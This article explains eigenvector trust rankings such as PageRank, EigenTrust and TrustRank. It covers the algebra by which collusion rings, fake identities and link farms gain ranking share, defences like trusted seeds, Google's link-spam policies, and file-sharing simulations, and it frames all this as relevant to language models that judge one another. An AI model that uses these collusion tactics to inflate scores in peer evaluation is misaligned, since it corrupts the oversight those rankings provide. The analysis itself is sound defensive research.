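# Manipulation of eigenvector trust rankings and what it means for AI oversight

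## How mutual scores become a ranking

An eigenvector ranking scores the members of a group using only the scores they give one another. Each member's score is the sum of the trust that the others place in it, weighted by their own scores, so trust from a highly rated member counts for more. Google built its early search ranking on this idea. Designers of file-sharing networks used it to steer people away from peers who upload fake files, bibliometricians use it to rank journals by citations, and since 2025 researchers have applied it to language models that judge one another's answers.

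The method assumes that whoever performs better also judges better. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) assumed that peers who provide honest files are likely to report honestly on others. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption about language models in *EigenBench*, which ranks models by how well they fit a stated set of values. They qualify it by saying that although kind models are probably better judges of kindness, plainspoken models may be no better than others at judging plainspokenness.

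If the assumption holds, better participants' votes should count for more. But some participants perform well, or seem to, and then judge dishonestly. Their votes gain weight too, and so do the votes of the participants they favour. Whether the weighting protects honest raters or dishonest ones depends on how much trust passes between the two groups, and simple algebra is enough to work out which.

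### The trust matrix and its eigenvector

When $n$ participants rate each other, their ratings can be written as a table called the trust matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{ij}$ is the share of its trust that rater $i$ gives to participant $j$. Each row sums to 1, so every rater has the same total amount of trust to hand out. Kamvar and colleagues point out that without this rule, a dishonest rater could assign its friends arbitrarily high values and outweigh everyone else. But the rule also makes each row relative, so a rater who finds everyone excellent and a rater who finds everyone mediocre can produce identical rows.

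The simplest way to combine the rows is a plain average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i T_{ij}$. An eigenvector ranking replaces the equal weights with the scores themselves:

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij}, \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad t = tT.$$

Here $t$ is a row of scores that sum to 1. It is a left eigenvector of $T$ with eigenvalue 1, which means that multiplying it by $T$ leaves it unchanged. The definition is an ordinary system of linear equations, so it isn't circular even though the scores appear on both sides.

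Three raters are enough to see it work. A gives 0.75 of its trust to B and 0.25 to C. B gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to C. C gives everything to A. The equations are then

$$t_A = 0.4\,t_B + t_C, \qquad t_B = 0.75\,t_A, \qquad t_C = 0.25\,t_A + 0.6\,t_B.$$

We can set $t_A$ to 20 for convenience. Then $t_B$ is 15 and $t_C$ is 5 + 9 = 14. These values satisfy the first equation, since 6 + 14 = 20. Dividing each by the total of 49 gives scores of 0.408 for A, 0.306 for B and 0.286 for C.

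The plain average gives 0.467 to A, 0.250 to B and 0.283 to C. It puts C ahead of B because C receives more trust in total, 0.85 against 0.75. The eigenvector ranking reverses their order because all of B's support comes from A, the highest-rated of the three, while most of C's comes from B.

The usual way to compute the scores for a large group is power iteration. It starts with equal scores, multiplies them by $T$ to get new scores, and repeats until the scores stop changing. The first round gives the plain average, and every later round reweights the raters by their latest scores.

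| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.250 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.350 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.288 | 0.306 |
| 4 | 0.421 | 0.305 | 0.274 |
| 8 | 0.406 | 0.305 | 0.288 |
| Limit | 0.408 | 0.306 | 0.286 |

The score $t_j$ can also be read as the fraction of time a walker spends at $j$ over a long walk, moving from rater $i$ to rater $j$ with probability $T_{ij}$. *PageRank* (Franceschet, 2010) describes the web version, in which a surfer clicks on random links forever. Chang and colleagues describe a version in which the office of judge rotates. Each judge appoints as successor the participant they think gave the best answer, and $t_j$ is the proportion of time that $j$ holds the office.

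The equations always have a solution, but they may have more than one. If the raters split into two cliques that ignore each other, any division of the score between the cliques satisfies $t = tT$. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, an early-1900s result about nonnegative matrices, guarantees a single solution when $T$ is irreducible, meaning that a chain of positive trust leads from every rater to every other. Even then, power iteration may not converge, because two raters who trust only each other will swap unequal starting scores forever. To guarantee convergence, the matrix must also be free of such fixed cycles.

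If a group receives trust from outside and gives none back, a random walker following the trust links eventually enters the group and never leaves, so the group ends up with the entire score.

### Restarts and trusted seeds

The standard repair is to interrupt the walk. At each step, with restart probability $\alpha$, the walker jumps back to a fixed starting distribution $s$; otherwise it follows the ratings as before:

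$$t = (1-\alpha)\,tT + \alpha s.$$

Much of the literature uses the damping factor $c = 1-\alpha$ instead. At the typical setting of $\alpha$ = 0.15, a jump occurs about every seven steps (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008, *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*).

The restart guarantees a single answer, because each round of power iteration shrinks the gap between any two candidate answers to at most $1-\alpha$ times its previous size. This factor also determines how quickly the iteration converges. At $\alpha = 0.15$, Franceschet estimates that 43 rounds give three digits of accuracy and 142 give ten.

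Unrolling the equation shows what $s$ does:

$$t = \alpha\left(s + (1-\alpha)\,sT + (1-\alpha)^2 sT^2 + \dots\right).$$

All score starts at $s$ and spreads along chains of endorsement, with longer chains counting for less, so the choice of $s$ matters a great deal. One option is the uniform distribution, which gives everyone a small score, deserved or not. The other is to put all of $s$ on trusted seeds, which are participants or judgements that somebody has chosen independently of the ranking. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, had an expert check a small set of web pages and let trust spread from the reputable ones. Kamvar and colleagues suggested using the first few peers to join a file-sharing network. They reasoned that a network's designers and early users have little motive to wreck it. With seeds, a participant scores zero if no chain of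 endorsement leads from a seed to them.

The name EigenTrust now covers versions with and without this repair, the part that matters most against cheating. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential to their algorithm. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) describes EigenTrust as "often" using them. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of network measures, defines it with no restart, as equivalent to PageRank (Google's web ranking) with a damping factor of 1. EigenBench also runs plain $t = tT$.

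All of these ingredients existed before web search made them famous. *Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) traces the eigenvector idea to Edmund Landau. In 1895 Landau objected that when chess scores are refined repeatedly, the resulting order depends on when one stops, as the order of B and C does in the table above. He proposed using the vector that refinement leaves unchanged. In 1949 John R. Seeley, unaware of Landau, ranked children from a table of who liked whom. According to *Axioms for Centrality* (2013), Seeley normalised the rows and took the left eigenvector, which is the $t = tT$ used here. Leo Katz added damping in 1953, and Hubbell added an outside preference vector, the precursor of $s$, in 1965. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich introduced the dominant eigenvector to the study of social status in 1972, and Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin ranked journals by a similar rule in 1976.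 The web versions followed in 1998. Kleinberg's *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* gave each page two scores, one as an authority and one as a hub that points to authorities. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) presented the Google prototype, with a database of at least 24 million pages. Franceschet concludes that Kleinberg worked independently of Brin and Page.

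### What a dishonest group can gain

The two kinds of cheating need different defences. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that the system counts as separate. In a collusion ring, distinct participants score each other higher than they would if they judged honestly. Checking identities or charging for them can stop a Sybil attack but not a ring, whose members would all pass the check.

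The arithmetic is the same for both at first. Divide the participants into honest raters and a dishonest group. The honest raters give the group a share $\varepsilon$ of their trust, and the group gives outsiders a share $\delta$ of its own. Write $g$ for the group's total score. In each round the group receives $\varepsilon$ of the honest raters' $1-g$ and keeps $1-\delta$ of what it already had. When the scores have settled,

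$$g = \varepsilon(1-g) + (1-\delta)g, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\delta}.$$

If raters within a camp differ, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are averages weighted by the raters' scores. As long as those two averages stay the same, how members distribute trust among themselves doesn't affect the total.

In a group of eight honest raters and two colluders, suppose first that $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and $\delta$ = 0.01. The honest raters are already suspicious of the colluders, giving them only 10% of their trust when two average members out of ten would get 20%. Under a plain average of all ten rows, the colluders get (8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.99)/10, or 28% of the score. Under $t = tT$ they get 0.1/0.11, or 91%, because the walker stays about 100 steps each time it enters the colluding pair and only about 10 each time it returns to the honest raters.

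The result reverses when $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and $\delta$ = 0.2. The colluders get 17% under the plain average but 5% under $t = tT$, because the honest raters give them almost no trust and the recursion therefore gives little weight to the colluders' votes for each other.

So recursive weighting can help or hurt. If $\varepsilon+\delta$ is below 1, the eigenvector gives the group more than the plain average does if and only if $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+\delta)$ exceeds the group's share of the head count. For two colluders in ten, the condition is that $\delta$ is less than four times $\varepsilon$.

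Honest raters determine $\varepsilon$ by how well they spot bad work, but the colluders choose $\delta$. A ring that understands the formula will push $\delta$ towards zero, where any positive $\varepsilon$ gives it all the trust. The favourable case therefore needs colluders who are careless or constrained. Blind judging is one constraint, since a rater who cannot tell whose work it is reading will struggle to direct its trust to its partners.

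A restart changes the balance. Let $\sigma$ be the share of $s$ that falls on the group. The same bookkeeping gives

$$g = \frac{\alpha\sigma + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)(\varepsilon+\delta)}.$$

Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli (2005), in *Inside PageRank*, derived a general balance of this sort for web pages. A community's total score is what it receives from restarts, plus a multiple of the score flowing in through links, minus the same multiple of the score that flows out or is lost at pages with no outgoing links. The multiple is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, about 5.7 at the usual setting. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, draw the practical consequence that once a group's links with the outside are fixed, its total score has an upper bound, and rearranging the links inside the group can only move score between members.

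If every seed is honest, $\sigma$ is zero and the group's share falls to

$$g = \frac{(1-\alpha)\varepsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)(\varepsilon+\delta)}.$$

For the two colluders among ten, the shares under each rule are as follows.

| Rule | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 | ε = 0.01, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 17% |
| t = tT, no restart | 91% | 5% |
| Uniform restart, α = 0.15 | 47% | 12% |
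| Honest seeds, α = 0.15 | 35% | 3% |
| Honest seeds, α = 0.5 | 9% | 1% |

With $\alpha$ = 0.15, honest seeds reduce the colluders' share in the first case from 91% to 35%, which is still somewhat above the plain average. Reducing it to 9% requires $\alpha$ = 0.5. Seeds are very effective at removing the colluders' control over $\delta$. If the pair in the first case stops giving outsiders anything, its share rises only from 35% to 36% at the lower $\alpha$, because the restart pulls the walker out about every seven steps whatever the colluders do.

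Raising $\alpha$ makes the ranking safer but discards more of what the peers know about each other, which was the reason for asking them. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, half of the total score comes directly from $s$, which is fixed before anyone has rated anyone, and the average chain of endorsement is one step long. An honest newcomer three or four endorsements away from the nearest seed gets very little. At $\alpha$ = 1, the ranking is just the list of seeds.

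The effect of $s$ is clearest when colluders create fake identities. If the two colluders in the second case register 98 more identities that vote as they do and attract no extra trust from the honest raters, their share under the plain average rises from 17% to 74%. With a uniform restart it rises from 12% to 45%, because each new identity receives its own portion of $s$. It stays at 5% with no restart and at 3% with honest seeds, because neither formula depends on the number of identities. Hopcroft and Sheldon reached a similar result for a related score, the chance that a walk hits a participant before its first restart. Extra identities can raise that score only by collecting restart probability and passing it on, so an operator can remove the gain by allowing restarts only at known participants.

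Unlike their score, the eigenvector score depends on a participant's own outgoing trust, so the first fake identity can help a cheat even when the next 98 are useless. Where the rules forbid rating oneself, a lone cheat must give all its trust to others, so $\delta$ is 1, and with $\varepsilon$ = 0.01 and no restart it holds about 1% of the score. If it adds one fake partner and the two give almost no trust to anyone else ($\delta$ = 0.01), the pair holds 50%. With restarts to honest seeds at $\alpha$ = 0.15, adding the partner raises the cheat's combined share only about sixfold, from 0.8% to 5%.

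All of this assumes the seeds are honest. If one seed in five belongs to the ring, $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the colluders in the first case again hold 47%, as they did with the uniform restart. If half the seeds belong to the ring, they hold 66%. Kamvar and colleagues recognized this danger and advised choosing very few seeds, perhaps just the designers of the network, which makes a bad seed less likely but more damaging. They left how best to choose the seeds to later work.

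## Link farms against Google's PageRank

PageRank counts a link as a rating of the page it points to, and anyone can add pages for the price of a domain name and some hosting. The standard version restarts its random walk at a page chosen uniformly, so every new page starts with a small score. A link farm collects these small scores and passes them to a page that the farm's owner wants people to find.

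Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina worked out in 2005 what the best link farm looks like and how much it raises the target page's PageRank. They didn't think they were giving spammers new ideas, since in their experience all the techniques were already in wide use.

### The best farm for one target

In their model, a spammer controls a target page and $k$ boosting pages, which exist only to raise the target's score. The cost of domains and hosting limits $k$. The farm may also receive links from pages that the spammer doesn't control, for instance when the spammer posts a link on an unmoderated message board. These are called hijacked links, and the score they pass to the farm is the leakage, $\lambda$.

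In the best farm, every booster links to the target and to nothing else, the target links back to the boosters, and all the hijacked links point to the target. Write $p$ for the target's score, $B$ for the boosters' combined score and $N$ for the number of pages on the web. With a damping factor of $c$, each page gets $(1-c)/N$ from restarts. Then

$$B = cp + \frac{k(1-c)}{N}, \qquad p = c(\lambda + B) + \frac{1-c}{N}.$$

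Substituting the first equation into the second gives the target's score:

$$p = \frac{1}{1-c^2}\left[c\lambda + \frac{(1-c)(ck+1)}{N}\right].$$

With no leakage, this simplifies to $(ck+1)/((1+c)N)$. At $c$ = 0.85 and $k$ = 100, the target scores about 46.5/$N$. The average page scores at most $1/N$, so the target's score is at least 46 times the average. Each additional booster adds the same 0.46/$N$, so a farm with 1,000 of them brings its target to 460/$N$.

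This arrangement is the best one because the score loses 15% with each click, since the random walker restarts that often. A booster that links straight to the target loses 15% once. If it linked to another booster first, it would lose 15% twice, and a link to an outside page might lead the walker away for good.

The target's own links matter just as much. If it had none, it would score only 12.9/$N$. Linking to its boosters sends the walker to pages that lead straight back. Each visit to the target then leads to a second visit with probability $c^2$, a third with probability $c^4$, and so on. Counting the first visit, the expected total is $1/(1-c^2)$, or about 3.6, which raises the score from 12.9/$N$ to 46.5/$N$. The score is the same whether the target links to all of its boosters or only one.

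The farm's 101 pages together score exactly 101/$N$, the same as 101 average pages, so the farm as a whole gains nothing. But the spammer needs only one page to appear in search results, and is willing to lower the other hundred to about half the average score each.

Outside links raise a target page's score far more than boosters do. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show that leakage, the score flowing in through outside links, has the same effect as adding boosters. By their formula, leakage equal to one average page's score helps the target as much as 6.7 boosters.

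### Farms that join forces

Suppose two spammers each own a farm with 100 boosters. If all 200 boosters link to both targets, neither score changes, because each target gets the average of the two original scores. But if the targets drop their links to the boosters and link only to each other, both scores nearly double. The table gives scores as multiples of $1/N$.

| Arrangement | Each target | Each booster | All 202 pages |
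|---|---|---|---|
| Separate farms | 46.5 | 0.55 | 202 |
| Shared boosters | 46.5 | 0.55 | 202 |
| Targets link only to each other | 86 | 0.15 | 202 |

The total stays at 202 because no new score enters from outside, but the walker divides its time differently. In a separate farm, every other click takes the walker from the target to a booster. When two targets link only to each other, the walker moves directly between them, and the boosters keep only the score they get from restarts.

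Du, Shi and Zhao (2007) note in *Using Spam Farm to Boost PageRank* that if the ranking counted a page's links to itself, the best target would link only to itself. With 100 boosters and no partner, it would then score 86/$N$, exactly what it gets in the alliance. Because the ranking excludes self-links, the target needs a link from a partner instead.

In larger alliances, members don't all gain equally, and some may lose. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered ten farms with 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 boosters. If every target links to every other, then by their formulas the PageRank of the smallest farm's target rises from 460/$N$ to about 4,150/$N$, and that of the largest farm's target rises from about 4,600/$N$ to 5,200/$N$. If the targets instead form a ring, each linking only to the next, the largest farm's target falls from about 4,600/$N$ to about 4,320/$N$. That farm's owner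 would do better to leave the ring or charge the others for staying.

The pattern of links between targets can determine how the farms divide their combined score. With four farms of 100 boosters each, there are 1,606 ways to link the targets so that each can be reached from every other. All of them give the same combined score, but a single target's score can range from 32/$N$ to 165/$N$ depending on the pattern. Members also have reason to reject small farms. For example, a ring of two farms with 20 and 10 boosters should admit a third only if it has at least 16.

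### Restarts at trusted pages

All of these gains start from the restarts that land on boosters. Uniform restarts make PageRank a symmetric scoring rule, meaning that its scores depend only on the pattern of links. By a general theorem, no symmetric rule that uses the links can be proof against fake identities.

If restarts go only to trusted pages outside the farm, the part of the formula that contains $k$ disappears:

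$$p = \frac{c\lambda}{1-c^2}.$$

A farm without outside links now scores zero, but it can still recycle any score that leaks in from outside. If the leakage is $\lambda$, then $c\lambda$ reaches the farm, and the target page can multiply that by at most 3.6. Alliances don't raise this limit for any one page, because a walker that leaves a page needs at least two clicks to return. A colluding group as a whole can hold up to $1/(1-c)$, or 6.7, times what arrives from outside.

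In 2004, Gyöngyi and colleagues tested trusted restarts on real data with TrustRank. They used the search engine AltaVista's complete August 2003 index, grouped into 31 million sites. To find candidate seeds, they ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites from which a reader can reach many others. Spam sites were common at the top of this list too, partly because some spammers had copied the entire Open Directory, a huge human-edited catalogue of websites, and the copies linked to nearly everything.

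The researchers took the top 25,000 candidates and dropped those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. They checked the 1,250 highest-ranked by hand and kept 178 as seeds. A seed had to be free of spam. It also had to have a clearly identifiable institution or company behind it, because the researchers thought such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

For the test, they ranked all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score. The top bucket contained 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. They drew 50 sites at random from each bucket and could classify 748 of the 1,000, finding 613 good and 135 spam sites. They then cut the TrustRank list into buckets of the same sizes.

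Almost 20% of the sites in PageRank's second bucket were spam, as were 50% of those in its ninth and tenth. TrustRank's top five buckets contained almost no spam. It moved spam sites from PageRank's second bucket down seven buckets on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were. Both rankings used the same links and the same damping factor, so the improvement came from the choice of restart pages.

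Still, the lead author judged both the candidate seeds and the test sites, which the researchers acknowledge could bias the results. The spammers in the 2003 index had presumably built their farms to beat ordinary PageRank. They had no reason yet to seek links from those 178 seeds or the sites near them.

Some honest sites also scored poorly. More than a third of all the sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave these a score of zero, however good they were, unless they were seeds. Its top ten buckets contained only 55% of the good sites in the sample. The researchers concluded that TrustRank cannot separate good sites from bad ones near the bottom of the ranking, where there are too few links to judge them by.

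Comparing a page's ordinary PageRank, $p$, with its score when restarts go only to known good pages, $\tilde p$, also gives a way to detect link farms. The ratio $(p-\tilde p)/p$ is the page's spam mass, the share of its PageRank that is lost when restarts to all other pages are removed. Gyöngyi and three colleagues published the method in full in 2006.

In the simplest case, where only the farm loses its restarts, a target with 100 boosters and no leakage has a spam mass of 1. With leakage worth 15 average pages, the spam mass drops to about one half. On the AltaVista data, the method flagged 25,000 sites, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that about 95% of them were targets of very large farms, though this percentage doesn't measure how many farms the method missed. They add that the method fails on targets that get most of their score through hijacked links.

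Other detectors use a farm's link structure. Software builds many farms and often gives thousands of pages exactly the same number of links, which seldom happens by chance. A group that holds nearly 6.7 times the score it receives from outside must be passing score around internally. Bloggers who often cite one another may do the same, so this test can detect collusion but not whether it is dishonest.

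Spammers can make a farm harder to spot by accepting a slightly lower score. Du and colleagues worked out the best farm for several such disguises. For example, if the target page has to link to some ordinary pages for cover, it should also link to every page that links only to it, so that it loses less of its score.

### Links that seeds do not stop

Trusted restarts remove the score that a spammer can gain just by creating pages, but they still pass trust along any link from a good page to a bad one. Gyöngyi and colleagues give an example with seven pages, four good and three bad. An expert checks three pages, accepts two as seeds and rejects the third as spam. The rejected page still scores 0.13, higher than one of the good pages, which scores 0.12, because one of the seeds links to the rejected page. Another good page scores zero because no page links to it.

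Spammers can get such links by posting them on message boards or by setting up what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a set of useful pages, such as copies of Unix documentation, with hidden links to spam. When honest authors link to the documentation, they also raise the spam's ranking. Spammers can also buy links. By 2007, Du and colleagues were describing an emerging business that auctioned links from highly ranked pages.

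Du and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2005 analysis, which had understated the danger of hijacked links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had treated leakage as fixed and concluded that every hijacked link should point to the target. But a spammer who can place one link on a page can often place several. In a six-page example, Du and colleagues showed that adding a link from the hijacked page to a booster raised the target's score from 0.4223 to 0.4245. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a hijacked page should link to the target and to all the boosters.

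The gain in their example is tiny, but it can be large. For example, if a spammer adds one link to the target on a message board page with ten honest links, the target gets 1/11, or 9%, of the score that the page passes on. If the spammer also adds links to 100 boosters, the target and boosters together get 101/111, or 91%. The boosters' share shrinks by 15% when they pass it to the target, which still receives 77% of the score that the page passes on.

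Boosters keep some value even when restarts go only to trusted pages. They contribute no score of their own, but they let the farm take a bigger share of the trust that a hijacked page passes on. The ranking's operator can block this by limiting how much trust one page may pass to a group of pages with the same owner, provided the operator can tell who owns them.

### Google's penalties and policies

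Google has dealt with links of this kind mainly through rules and penalties. Site owners can also tag a link "nofollow" or "sponsored" to signal that Google should not treat it as an ordinary endorsement. The owner of a message board can easily reduce the leakage of ranking credit by tagging every link that visitors post. Tagging does nothing about a site that sells links, because the buyer is paying for the ranking credit that a tag would withhold.

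Google's current spam policies therefore require paid links to carry one of the two tags. Google accepts buying and selling tagged links as a normal part of the web's economy. It treats untagged paid links as link spam, along with free products given in exchange for a link, excessive link swaps and links created by automated programs.

Sites that sell links have more to lose than booster pages, which have no standing and are easily replaced. A respected site has spent years earning the trust that makes its links worth buying. Google's *A reminder about selling links that pass PageRank* (2013) warns that a site that sells links will first lose its trusted standing in Google's search results.

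Google enforces its link rules through automated systems and human reviewers, who can impose a penalty called a manual action. Reporting a link seller may not get that seller penalized. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Why Google Seems To Not Penalize Sites After Paid Backlink Reports*, Google staff said they use such reports to improve the algorithms and don't act on each one, so any effect can take months.

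The best-known automated measure is Penguin, which Google (2012) announced as a change that would lower the rankings of sites that violated its quality guidelines. Penguin targeted link schemes and other tricks such as keyword stuffing, but Google declined to name the specific signals it used. Search Engine Land's *Google Launches “Penguin Update” Targeting Webspam In Search Results* reported Google's estimate that the change would affect about 3% of searches. *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* (Cutts, 2013) reported that a new version, released in May 2013, noticeably affected 2.3% of US English searches.

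Those percentages measure the share of searches whose results changed, not how much spam Penguin removed or how many honest sites it demoted by mistake. According to a Search Engine Roundtable headline from June 2018, Google said it had cut link spam by almost half, but that figure is also the company's own measure of its success.

Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* explains that Penguin penalised whole sites until 2016, and that sites could wait a long time to be reassessed. Google's *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* (2016) said that Penguin would now devalue spam instead of lowering the ranking of an entire site, and would reassess pages whenever Google recrawled them. Google's *A reminder on qualifying links and our link spam update* (2021) likewise describes "identifying and nullifying" spam links.

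Site owners don't fully control who links to them, so if bad incoming links led to a penalty, a spammer could aim some at a competitor. This is a good reason to ignore bad links rather than punish the pages that receive them, whether or not it was Google's reason. Ignoring the links defeats the attack, but it also means that a spammer who gets caught loses only what the links cost.

Some tactics in Google's current policies don't require buying individual links. One is to buy an expired domain and reuse it mainly to exploit its ranking. Google's examples include a casino site on the former domain of an elementary school and sales links on a site that a government agency once used. Such institutions are similar to those that the TrustRank researchers preferred as seeds. If such a domain remains a seed after it is sold, the buyer receives restarts directly.

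Another tactic is to place a page on somebody else's well-ranked site, such as a "best casinos" page on a medical site. The page benefits because Google normally presumes that it matches the quality of the rest of the site. Google's remedy now depends on the searcher's location. Outside the European Economic Area, Google may take manual action against the page. Inside the area, it may instead rank that part of the site separately on its own merits, though that part doesn't immediately lose the main site's advantages.

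### PageRank in the antitrust record

The US antitrust case over Google's search monopoly revealed some details of the current ranking system. To decide on remedies, the court had to determine which ranking signals depended on data from Google's users, because the plaintiffs wanted Google to share those signals with competitors. One exhibit, the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), contains notes of a conversation between Kim and James Allan, Google's expert on information retrieval, which describe PageRank as a single signal relating to "distance from a known good source" and as one input to a page's quality score.

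The original PageRank used uniform restarts, so it had no known good sources. The description therefore suggests that Google moved to some form of trusted seeds. But it is a single line in the notes of a call, and it leaves open how Google picks the sources, how many it uses and when it made the change.

The word "distance" is also ambiguous. It could loosely describe a random walk from the seeds, as in TrustRank, or it could mean the length of the shortest chain of links from a seed. With the second meaning, a farm would gain nothing by recycling trust, but a single hijacked link from a page close to a seed could help it as much as a hundred such links.

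In its September 2025 remedies opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called PageRank "a key quality signal". The court also found that quality scores rely mostly on sources other than user data. To support that finding, it quoted a question the plaintiffs' lawyer put to Allan, which suggested that most of the quality signal comes from the web page itself. That would leave little room for links, but the finding itself doesn't rule them out. According to Kim's notes, Google's engineers don't count links between pages as user data, so even a score built entirely from links would fit the finding.

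The record therefore gives no figure for how much links matter to the quality score, but it does show that Google uses links in more than one part of its ranking system. According to Kim's notes, a separate score for how well a page matches a search also uses links, along with the words on the page and users' clicks. The court also mentions two exhibits suggesting that the popularity signal uses the number of links between pages.

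It is hard to credit seeds with protecting Google's results. The algebra shows that trusted restarts make boosters worthless on their own, TrustRank cleaned up the top of a real ranking, and Google now seems to use something similar. But Google also added Penguin, manual penalties, spam scores, click data and machine-learned signals. By 2016, it was describing Penguin as one of more than 200 signals. These other measures could have hidden a failure of the seeds, or Penguin may have received some of the credit even though seeds provided most of the protection.

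To separate the effects, someone would have to switch off the seeds, leave everything else in place and compare the results while spammers were free to adapt. Google could run this test internally. The nearest public equivalent is the comparison on AltaVista's 2003 index, but spammers had no chance to respond to it.

Spammers' current methods offer some indirect evidence that seeds made boosters worthless. If they did, spammers should have turned to getting links and reputation from real sites, and Google's current policies devote much space to paid links, expired domains and hosted pages. But message-board spam was common by 2004 and link auctions had appeared by 2007, so spammers already had reasons to use such methods. Some gave up on links and produced content instead. Kim recalled content farms that paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic, a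 problem that led Google to set up its page quality team around 2008.

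## EigenTrust and colluding users in file-sharing networks

Trusted seeds are easier to evaluate in file-sharing networks than in web search, where Google combines them with many other defences. Researchers have simulated EigenTrust alone under a range of attacks, and one team ran it on a month of complete records from a real network.

In a peer-to-peer network such as Gnutella, users copy files directly from one another's computers. By 2003, malicious users were answering almost any search with decoy files that didn't work. One user can supply any number of decoys, so Kamvar and colleagues designed EigenTrust to identify malicious users rather than bad files.

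### From download ratings to trust scores

After each download, a peer marks the file as good or bad. Its opinion of another peer is the number of good files it got from that peer minus the number of bad ones. EigenTrust replaces negative balances with zero and divides each balance by the rater's total:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\max(\text{good}_{ij}-\text{bad}_{ij},\,0)}{\sum_k \max(\text{good}_{ik}-\text{bad}_{ik},\,0)}.$$

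Suppose a peer has downloaded eight good files and two bad ones from X, three good files from Y, and one good file and five bad ones from Z. Subtracting bad files from good ones gives balances of 6, 3 and −4, so X gets two thirds of the peer's trust, Y gets one third and Z gets nothing. A stranger would also get nothing, so the trust scores don't reflect the peer's bad experience with Z.

EigenTrust ignores negative balances, which limits the harm users can do by colluding to lower someone else's reputation. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls this attack collusive slandering. A ring can withhold its trust from an honest peer, but its complaints cannot cancel the trust that others give.

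If a peer trusts nobody, EigenTrust assigns all its trust to the pre-trusted peers, the network's trusted seeds. The scores then follow the restart equation, with restarts divided equally among the pre-trusted peers. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

The network has no central server, so the peers must compute the trust scores themselves. A peer that computed its own score could lie about it, so EigenTrust assigns each peer several "score managers", other peers that compute its score separately and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a collective with more than 40% of the network could corrupt these votes. Their simulations assume that the scores are computed correctly.

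Peers use the scores to choose where to download from. Always choosing the most trusted source worked badly even without malicious peers. In a test with 20 honest peers, one peer was on course to serve almost every request it could answer, and it was a different peer in each run. EigenTrust instead picks sources at random in proportion to their scores. It also gives peers with a score of zero a 10% chance of selection, so that newcomers can earn a reputation.

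### The original simulations

Most of the simulations had 60 ordinary good peers, three pre-trusted peers and a varying number of malicious ones. The malicious peers had an advantage because they connected to the ten best-connected peers and so received many requests.

| Malicious peers' strategy | Share of network | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| A: upload only bad files, each acting alone | Up to 70% | About 10% of downloads bad |
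| B: upload only bad files and trust one another | Up to 70% | About 10% of downloads bad |
| C: also upload good files part of the time | 27% | Up to 28% of downloads bad |
| D: some upload only good files and endorse partners who upload bad ones | 39% | About 5,000 bad downloads for 500 good uploads |

EigenTrust worked well against types A and B. When 40% of peers belonged to a type B collective, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust, compared to about 10% with it. Roughly half of the remaining bad downloads were honest mistakes by ordinary peers, who uploaded a bad file 5% of the time.

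In strategy B, the malicious peers form a closed chain in which each gives all its trust to the next. A random walker that enters the chain stays there until the next restart. But peers that upload only bad files get almost no trust from honest peers, so the walker rarely enters. Kamvar and colleagues note that without pre-trusted peers, the chain would greatly raise its members' scores.

Strategy C gets around this by having malicious peers earn some trust with good files. The collective did the most damage when its members uploaded good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. However, in one run with 30% good files, the malicious peers had to supply 1,850 good files to spread 5,000 bad ones.

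Strategy D is more efficient because it divides the work. "Spies" upload only good files, so other users have no reason to rate them poorly, and they give all their trust to partners who upload only bad files. With about 500 good uploads, the two groups caused around 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as strategy C did for the same effort. Kamvar and colleagues reported these counts but no percentage for D. They concluded that EigenTrust still did better than choosing sources at random, whatever the mix of spies and partners.

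Kamvar and colleagues also discussed two attacks without simulating them. In the first, an attacker fills the pool of newcomers with fake identities, uses each one for a single bad upload and discards it. This would exploit EigenTrust's 10% chance of choosing a peer with no score, and would crowd out honest newcomers. They suggested requiring each new account to solve a puzzle that a computer couldn't. In the second attack, a peer sends a virus once in every hundred uploads. EigenTrust has no defense against this, because 99 good files minus one bad one still leaves the peer with a balance of 98.

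### Fake accounts and dishonest seeds

Fake accounts can also raise the score of their owner's main account. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) tested this in a simulated online market, averaging results over 100 attackers. Each attacker created fake accounts that exchanged positive ratings with the main account. One fake account measurably raised the attacker's score, and with 50, the score more than doubled.

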